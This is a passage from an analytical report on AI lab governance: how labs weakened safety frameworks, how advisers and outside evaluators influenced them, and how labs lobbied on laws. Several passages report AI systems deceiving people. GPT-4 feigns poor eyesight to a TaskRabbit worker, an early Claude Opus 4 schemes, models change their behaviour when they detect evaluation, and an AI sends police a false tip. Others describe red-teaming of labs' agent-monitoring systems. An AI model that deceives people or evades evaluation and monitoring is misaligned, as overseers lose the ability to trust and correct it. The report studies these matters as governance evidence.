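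OpenAI's result shows that a good score guarantees little. It got the point for advancing AI safety research even though it closed its Superalignment team during the period studied. The study did not count OpenAI's pledge of computing power to that team because the pledge was not part of the White House commitments.

The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway. To measure a promise's effect, one must know what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did in response and whether they would have done it anyway.

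### What the companies did

Zhu's data show whether the text weakened and, less certainly, whether companies told their readers about the changes. None of these studies can establish whether companies' conduct changed. The White House study comes closest, but it measures what companies disclosed about their conduct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks have so far been limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

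A lab's written safety commitments are a poor guide to its conduct. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it delayed training its next model. OpenAI apparently did not keep its pledge of computing power for alignment, though it never withdrew the pledge.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety claims with deep, secure access to non-public information. For a safety framework, the most useful record would list every time the rules called for a delay or a stronger safeguard, and what the company did next. Even with such a record, a lab might keep all its promises to test a model and learn little from the results. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change how they behave, and that full access to a model's weights does not solve this.

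### Drift or competition

Zhu's results fit the mission-drift account, which predicts many small steps away from earlier promises. In nine of the twelve pairs, most changes to existing commitments were weakenings. The account also fits the changelogs' vagueness, since a company that is slowly loosening its promises has little reason to itemise the changes. Zhu considers a more innocent explanation, that changelog writers describe a revision by its themes and lose track of the details, but that should obscure improvements as often as weakenings. Zhu suggests that the writers may simply be keener on the new policies they are introducing, and does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything.

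Microsoft and Naver weakened about 70% of the existing commitments they changed, which counts against the drift account because neither company was founded to keep AI safe from commercial incentives. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the combined figure was 89%. Both published their first frameworks in 2023, before anyone had tried to follow one, so they probably had more to correct. Their higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily show that the labs with the highest ideals moved furthest from them.

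On the competition account, companies that watch each other would be expected to weaken their commitments, whatever their founders intended. Some of the texts support this directly. OpenAI's changelog, for instance, lists an exception that applies when rivals are less careful. Competition explains the companies' vagueness less well, because a lab that loosens a promise in response to rivals can say so publicly, as Anthropic did when it loosened its pause commitment.

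Competition also does not explain why companies loosened promises that were easy to keep. Anthropic could have kept a list of worrying capabilities without losing its place at the frontier, and Microsoft could surely have held a meeting every six months. Zhu's data record what kind of promise each company changed but not how much of a burden it would have been to keep. With that information, the two accounts would lead to different predictions. If competition were the cause, companies should mostly have loosened the most burdensome promises.

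## What outside advisers and evaluators changed

Outsiders need access to a lab to learn how it behaves, and leverage to change its behaviour. An informal adviser can only persuade, but a funder with a board seat can vote, a member of an advisory council can resign in public, and an evaluator can publish its findings if its agreement with the lab allows this. A famous name on a list of advisers is weak evidence of influence, because respected advisers help a lab reassure recruits and donors even if it ignores their advice.

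### Early advisers and donors

OpenAI named five advisers when it launched in 2015. Yoshua Bengio, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine were leading machine learning researchers, Alan Kay was a pioneer of personal computing, and Vishal Sikka ran Infosys, an Indian technology company and one of OpenAI's first funders. The announcement gave them no powers. Bengio's best-documented contribution was to hiring. According to a 2016 Wired article, he drew up a list of the field's best researchers for Brockman, who began recruiting them. The list mattered a good deal to a lab that thought progress depended mainly on talent, but it did not affect how OpenAI governed itself.

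Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AGI could kill everyone, helped DeepMind find its first large investor by introducing Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, Fear and Money*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype with similar worries about AI, also invested. Such backers may have encouraged DeepMind's founders to ask Google for a safety board, though Google let that board lapse. After Google bought DeepMind, the early investors no longer had votes in the company.

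Tallinn also led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. The next year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, provided most of a $580 million round. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were the main funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's *Empire of AI*, reports that funding for AI safety research linked to the movement exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The growing community supplied Anthropic with staff and refilled OpenAI's safety teams after Anthropic's founders left. Members urged each other on internet forums to join the labs that seemed most in need of watching, such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

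Donors who influence a lab this way have no control over the result. The recruits answered to the lab's managers, and some of their safety work turned out to be commercially valuable. Hao writes that many of the recruits felt Altman had co-opted their work. Tallinn has praised Anthropic's focus on safety but has also wondered publicly whether it should be handling such dangerous technology at all.

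### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, which gives away money for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, tried for more direct influence. In March 2017 it explained why it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership.

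Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work its money funded. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, a lab at the forefront of research would have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and for careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that close ties to a leading lab would make safety research more respectable.

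Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs largely because of its technical advisers' views, and at least two of those advisers worked for the organisation it was about to fund. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance, and Open Philanthropy had also talked to other labs and safety groups, but the disclosure didn't show how much the friendships had influenced its judgment.

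Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether it led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", with informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years. It does not appear to have published any results. People close to Open Philanthropy have said that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. By one second-hand account, this led to improvements that confidentiality agreements keep them from describing. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it or compare the improvements with what OpenAI would have done anyway.

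OpenAI's move toward publishing less probably began before Karnofsky joined its board, although it looks like his work. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter, while Karnofsky was on the board, that it expected to publish less. But Sutskever had predicted this in his January 2016 email, and Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that OpenAI's recent statements already fitted its view. Karnofsky was also a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit company and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. The public record does not show whether he shaped those decisions or just accepted them.

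He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. If her connection to Open Philanthropy helped her get the seat, as some observers suspect, her 2023 vote to dismiss Altman may be the grant's most important consequence.

### Whether the grant bought an endorsement

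Critics suspected at the time that OpenAI wanted something other than the money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017), not the investor Reid Hoffman, noted that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI was expected to have. He argued that so small a sum made little difference to OpenAI, so it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that a year later, someone deciding where to give would take it as an endorsement of OpenAI, or even as a sign that the whole field agreed.

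A commenter on the post suggested that little of the pledged billion might be in OpenAI's bank account. This was a good guess, since the nonprofit received $137 million in cash. That figure probably includes the Open Philanthropy grant, which would make the grant about 22% of the total. So the money did matter, which undermines the first step of Hoffman's argument. Hoffman replied that if the sum was significant, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand a lab that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

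The grant's defenders say that OpenAI would have survived without it by turning to investors sooner. This is plausible, since the founders were planning a for-profit company within months. In that case, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for slightly longer. Whether it also sped up OpenAI's research depends on how soon investors would have replaced the money.

Hoffman's argument about the endorsement was stronger. Open Philanthropy hoped to lend legitimacy to safety research by associating it with a leading lab, and it could hardly have done that without also lending some to the lab. Another commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. That was probably true of engineers in general, but people worried about AI risk had more reason to distrust a lab that promised to spread AI as widely as possible, so Open Philanthropy's approval mattered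 most to them.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world. He guessed that without OpenAI, a company less interested in the risks would have been doing similar work. He said much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, though he didn't name a decision it had changed.

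By July 2025 Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about unusual governance structures. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he had favoured them partly because so little else in the field had seemed solid. He now gave more weight to the risk that they would go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash, and he called Anthropic's trust an "ongoing experiment". He had joined Anthropic that year. The interviewer estimated his family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, and Karnofsky agreed that listeners should take this into account. By the time of Anthropic's share offering, the stake was worth far more.

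Others have made the same move. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said that he would help design Claude's character and that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Someone who joins a lab can change its work directly, which few outsiders can do. But each move leaves one fewer outsider, and those who remain have to assess their former colleagues.

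### Google's nine-day council

Google tried a more public arrangement. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise it on applying its 2018 AI Principles but could not block a product. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a summary.

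Most of the objections concerned one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. Google had wanted a range of perspectives, but the petitioners argued that badly designed AI already did the most harm to the groups whose rights she opposed. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because employees had fought Google's work on military drones a year earlier. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat within days.

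On 4 April Google abolished the council before it had met, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". James complained afterwards that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility. Vox criticised the council's design, arguing that its members were unpaid and had no power, and that nobody could understand everything Google was doing with AI in four meetings a year. On that view, the council would have achieved little even with eight uncontroversial members.

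Google's advisory council never met or gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have taken it. DeepMind's safety board had met once. Google's own employees did change the company's mind, as they had over Project Maven, and Google depended on them in a way it never depended on the council.

### From short tests to desks inside the labs

Unlike most advisers, evaluators can gather their own evidence. In early 2023, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself to other machines, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It could not, but in one exercise it claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

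The team that later became METR worked only with early versions of GPT-4 and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. OpenAI described the results in its own technical report. METR's staff have since stressed that they lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and had no official oversight of the labs.

Evaluators were also short of time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. In August METR published an evaluation of GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the text.

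Outside evaluators' access improved quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. METR used this access to assess how much danger came from AI agents working inside the companies. It stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but without the statement they would have to guess whether anything important was missing.

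In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; the nonprofit Transluce; and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for looking inside models.

| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | What the lab may hold back |
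|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tests, early 2023 | Early versions of the model, without further training | Little of their own; OpenAI reported the results | Anything under the confidentiality agreement |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models and their raw reasoning | METR's own report | Redacted details, with a statement from METR on whether they mattered |
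| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what employees see | Their own reports, with no veto for Anthropic | Narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Their own reports, though OpenAI may ask for a delay | Confidential information |

What a lab lets an evaluator examine probably matters more than what it redacts. When a lab removes a passage, the evaluator knows what is missing and can tell readers whether it was important. If the lab never let the evaluator look at something, neither of them may have anything to report. METR has better terms on access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, although Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI, however, uses four groups with different methods, so one group's mistake is less likely to go unnoticed.

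Money is a fairly small problem for METR. It is funded by donations and has a policy of not taking payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, counts OpenAI's rival Anthropic among its investors. This need not bias Goodfire's work, but it suggests how hard it is to find people who can study frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them.

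Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### What the labs did differently

OpenAI has given an unusually precise account of how it used outside advice. In August 2025, it released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. Before the release, METR and other reviewers examined OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain the models to do harm. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. The reviewers improved the tests and the paper describing them, but OpenAI did not say that they affected its decision to release the models.

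An evaluator came closer to affecting a release in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to use that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic worked to fix the problem and released a later version. But Anthropic said its own tests had found much the same behaviour, so it might have done this work without Apollo's advice.

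Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) examined the section on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR released its original review together with an updated one that anticipated changes by Anthropic to the public report. METR's comments may well have prompted those changes, but they concerned an argument published three months earlier.

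Evaluators seem to have had the most practical effect on how labs monitor their own AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In October 2026 METR published similar work on OpenAI, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, done with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, an important stage of training. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. This change followed a published finding, though OpenAI may already have been planning it.

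None of these evaluators could have forced a lab to do anything. The attorneys general could, and campaigners who had no power over OpenAI themselves got results by petitioning them. One campaigner, Bracy, claims credit for California's involvement in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), and now wants the federal securities regulator to take an interest too. At Anthropic, evaluators could take an alarming finding to the trustees. If METR found something similar at Google DeepMind and Google's managers ignored it, METR could do little except publish.

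## What the labs sought from governments and what they promised them

Only a government can make every lab follow the same rule. OpenAI's staff were discussing their models in Congress by 2019, when the company had no product to sell. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all writing to California politicians about a single bill. By 2026, the US government was also a customer of the labs and was pressing them to loosen some of their own limits.

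### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was the right one. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It also wanted governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Three of the seven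 people credited with the post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the policy director Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI then released the model in steps, publishing versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it gave research groups at four institutions access to the larger versions. Among them, Cornell studied whether people believed machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model.

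*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported little sign that GPT-2 was being misused. The team had watched online forums and found people talking about abusing the model, but they showed little technical skill and no progress towards doing it. The team could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Two groups of students had also copied the model. One, in Munich, decided not to publish its copy, while the other, at Brown University, published partly to prove that copying the model was possible.

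Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt. In a post quoted by The Next Web, one complained that journalists had seen the full model but no researchers had. According to IEEE Spectrum, machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how "unremarkable" the technology was. That was too harsh, given GPT-2's result on a test cited in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, in which a model has to predict a word from a long passage. GPT-2 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among nine equally likely words, compared with 99 for the previous best system and one or two for people.

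The lack of misuse does not show that the delay worked, because the danger may have been small anyway. The delay lost OpenAI no sales, since it was not yet selling anything. From 2020 it sold access to its models but kept the models themselves private, and in 2023 it told the US Senate that it did so "in part to protect its intellectual property". Withholding models had begun as a safety experiment and had become part of OpenAI's business, although it still let the company watch for misuse.

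### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) proposed that the government consider licensing or registering AI models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have to have such models tested internally and externally, and publish the results. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal calling Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs", and argued that the licensing plan was not ready.

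Altman also cited OpenAI's own structure to reassure the senators. He pointed to the profit caps, the nonprofit's claim to all profits above them, and its sole right to govern AGI. All three ended in October 2025. The testimony did not oblige OpenAI to keep them, but a legislator who relied on them in 2023 would have had less reason to write a law.

In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a meeting in June 2022 and a seven-page paper that September, based on documents released by the European Commission. The draft AI Act imposed strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though it could be used in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It wanted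 to exempt tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and to be allowed to make urgent safety updates without a long official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general models in a separate category with fewer duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals.

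Altman's two positions can be reconciled. The licences would have applied to models above a capability level he did not define, while the European rules would have applied to products OpenAI already sold. A company that thought the serious dangers lay ahead would want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3, but so would a company protecting its sales. Altman's later testimony better supports the commercial explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025, with far more capable models on the market, he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

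### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two months after Altman's first Senate appearance, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The governments of the UK and South Korea announced another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | The same seven and nine others, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu |
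| Main promises | Test models with outside experts; share information about risks; protect model weights; reward people who report flaws; mark AI-made sound and images; report what models can and cannot do; study social risks; apply AI to major problems | Publish a safety framework; set thresholds for intolerable risk; explain how safeguards will keep models below them |
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful than any yet released | Models that match or exceed the most advanced |
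| Left to each company | Which tests to run, which experts to use and how much to spend | Where to put the thresholds and which safeguards to use |
| How long they last | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date, but a company may change its approach if it explains why in public |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. A fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also contains a promise to pursue legislation. The commitments about particular models did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were already on sale. The document did not provide for an inspector or a penalty, and by the end of 2024 companies had on average met only about half of the indicators that Wang and colleagues checked.

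The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contained little that was new for the three labs, since each had already published a safety framework. OpenAI's progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with the framework the company had released five months before the summit. The commitments probably mattered more for companies that had no framework. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

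Besides agreeing to publish a document, the companies that signed the Seoul text promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise has no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment and OpenAI's exception for careless rivals are both hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer that they may revise their approach under the text and that they explained their reasons. A company can also avoid breaking the promise by raising its thresholds.

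Rost argues that, in practice, voluntary commitments like these govern the most capable AI, and that they have the weakest design of the six arrangements compared. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but a commitment is weak by almost any standard if each company defines it, monitors its own compliance and can rewrite it.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener tried to turn promises of this kind into law. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan that met certain standards, and would have let the state sue them for falling short even if nobody had been harmed.

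Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill without large changes. In a letter of 23 July, it agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it thought the science was too young for the state to dictate methods, and wrote that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted each company to choose what went into its plan, with defects in the plan making the company more likely to be liable if a catastrophe followed.

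Liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. If a hypothetical lab worth $50 billion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion, but the lab's owners would expect to lose only $50 million. They would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. This is a good argument for letting a state act before harm occurs. Anthropic would reply that a state agency with little experience of frontier models might demand the wrong precautions.

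Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes, including dropping a proposed regulator. On 21 August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He would have preferred a federal law for national security risks but doubted Congress would act in time.

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that federal agencies understood biological and nuclear threats better than California's did. As evidence of federal progress, it cited the voluntary commitments of 2023 and three bills in Congress that it supported, none of which would have required a lab to make a safety plan. OpenAI said the bills would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and pay for education.

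Wiener answered that OpenAI did not "criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but hardly to what the plans would contain. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

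### The laws that passed

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It has been in force since January 2026, and on several points it is close to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety plan | Must meet standards in the bill | The company decides | The company decides, and must then follow its plan |
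| New regulator | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | Generally 15 days |
| Grounds for state action before harm | An inadequate plan, among others | A missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophe | A missing or ignored plan, false statements or an unreported incident |

SB 53 does not include the liability rule that was central to Anthropic's proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It still endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic may have decided that half of its proposal was better than nothing, but that half was also the easier one to comply with for a company that already published a plan.

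OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed the EU code that summer, as CIO Dive notes. Under this proposal, a voluntary signature would have counted as meeting a duty under state law, although companies also use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

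New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the deadline Anthropic had called too short in California. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Anthropic took in that much roughly every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine would matter mainly because it publicly establishes that a lab broke the law. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version New York's governor signed, while asking for a federal law.

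Laws of this type depend on what the labs choose to write. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that the frameworks are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. California's SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a company that can be penalised for ignoring its own plan has a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after the law came into force, but the law was probably not the main cause, since staff had been discussing the change long before.

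### Money in elections

The labs' leaders and staff also began to spend on elections. Brockman was an early funder of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. The group started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman wanted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York, to lose the June primary. But OpenAI's biggest donors among the staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and allied groups, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). At Anthropic, staff and executives gave to the same side. The OpenAI employees' donations are some evidence against the theory that equity turns staff against safety rules, since many of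 these donors presumably owned shares in the company.

Brockman was spending his own money, and OpenAI had supported the signed RAISE Act. Still, a legislator considering sponsoring a similar bill would notice that OpenAI's president had helped fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor. That threat may have weakened somewhat since. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and that pro-safety groups did well.

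### The Pentagon's terms

The federal government wanted fewer limits on its use of AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. After blacklisting Anthropic in a dispute over using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon agreed with Google in spring 2026 to use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", Axios reported. Google had dropped its ban on weapons work a year earlier.

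Under such terms, the law is the only limit on what the Pentagon does with a model, and no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had wanted its contract to include limits that the law did not. The full $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so it could afford to lose the contract, though it may also have lost other customers because of the blacklisting.

Anthropic had once wanted to leave judgments about military uses to the federal government. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, it asked California to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from the harms for which a developer could be liable, and said the federal government was the right place to debate them. Two years later it was in dispute with that government over two military uses of its models. Its refusal to allow them kept its own models from being used that way but did not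 stop the Pentagon from buying other companies' models, which only a law or a common position among the suppliers could have done.

### The Accord of September 2026

In spring 2026 the Trump administration was considering a group of officials and technology executives that would check new models before release. It ended up with something looser. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

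Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start before the standards they are supposed to apply are settled, and the companies will choose and presumably pay them. Even so, the agreement goes further than the 2023 commitments, which did not include outside auditors. Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028.

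*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the arrangement as companies regulating themselves, and potentially each other, with the president's blessing. The White House soon went further. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, the administration declared that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". A government that is also a large customer can make a voluntary system feel compulsory, but companies cannot predict or challenge its demands as easily as they could a statute.

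Altman has also suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a public investment fund, which could pay returns to citizens. This would spread some of the gains from AI more widely, as OpenAI's founders promised. But it would also give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's growth while it is deciding how strictly to regulate the company. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff already have a similar interest.

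### Rules for rivals, or promises instead of rules

The labs say they want rules that bind everyone. Critics such as Leufer think the labs use voluntary promises to prevent binding rules. If the labs' explanation is right, they can be expected to support a law that covers their competitors, even an imperfect one. If the critics are right, the labs can be expected to praise regulation in general but oppose specific bills, arguing that their promises make such laws unnecessary.

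OpenAI's conduct in California mostly fits the critics' prediction. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI cited the 2023 commitments to argue against a state law, although the White House had presented them as a step towards legislation. A preference for one national rule is reasonable, since fifty different ones would be expensive to follow, but a California law alone would have bound most of OpenAI's main rivals, because OpenAI itself described the state as home to the industry's biggest companies. OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal and its support for the final RAISE Act do not fit the prediction. However, it gave up little in the short term by taking either position, because Congress was not close to creating a licence and New York's governor had already negotiated a milder act.

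Anthropic has a better claim to have wanted rules for its rivals. It gave qualified support to SB 1047 when OpenAI opposed it, endorsed SB 53, and by June 2026 was asking for more than transparency. But it also helped weaken SB 1047, and it already did most of what the duties it favoured would require. Making competitors adopt the same practices would improve safety if the practices are good, but it would help Anthropic's business even if they aren't. The autumn 2026 proposals to pace AI development are more demanding, because a binding limit on speed would also restrict Anthropic's own growth.

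Google's record fits the critics' account, though there are fewer cases to judge by. It lobbied for lighter European rules, raised concerns about SB 1047 and signed every major set of voluntary commitments. Its position on regulation also has to serve its advertising, phone and cloud businesses, so it is weaker evidence of what DeepMind's leaders would have asked for. DeepMind does not negotiate separately from Google. If its founders had won their independence in 2021, they could have publicly taken a different position.
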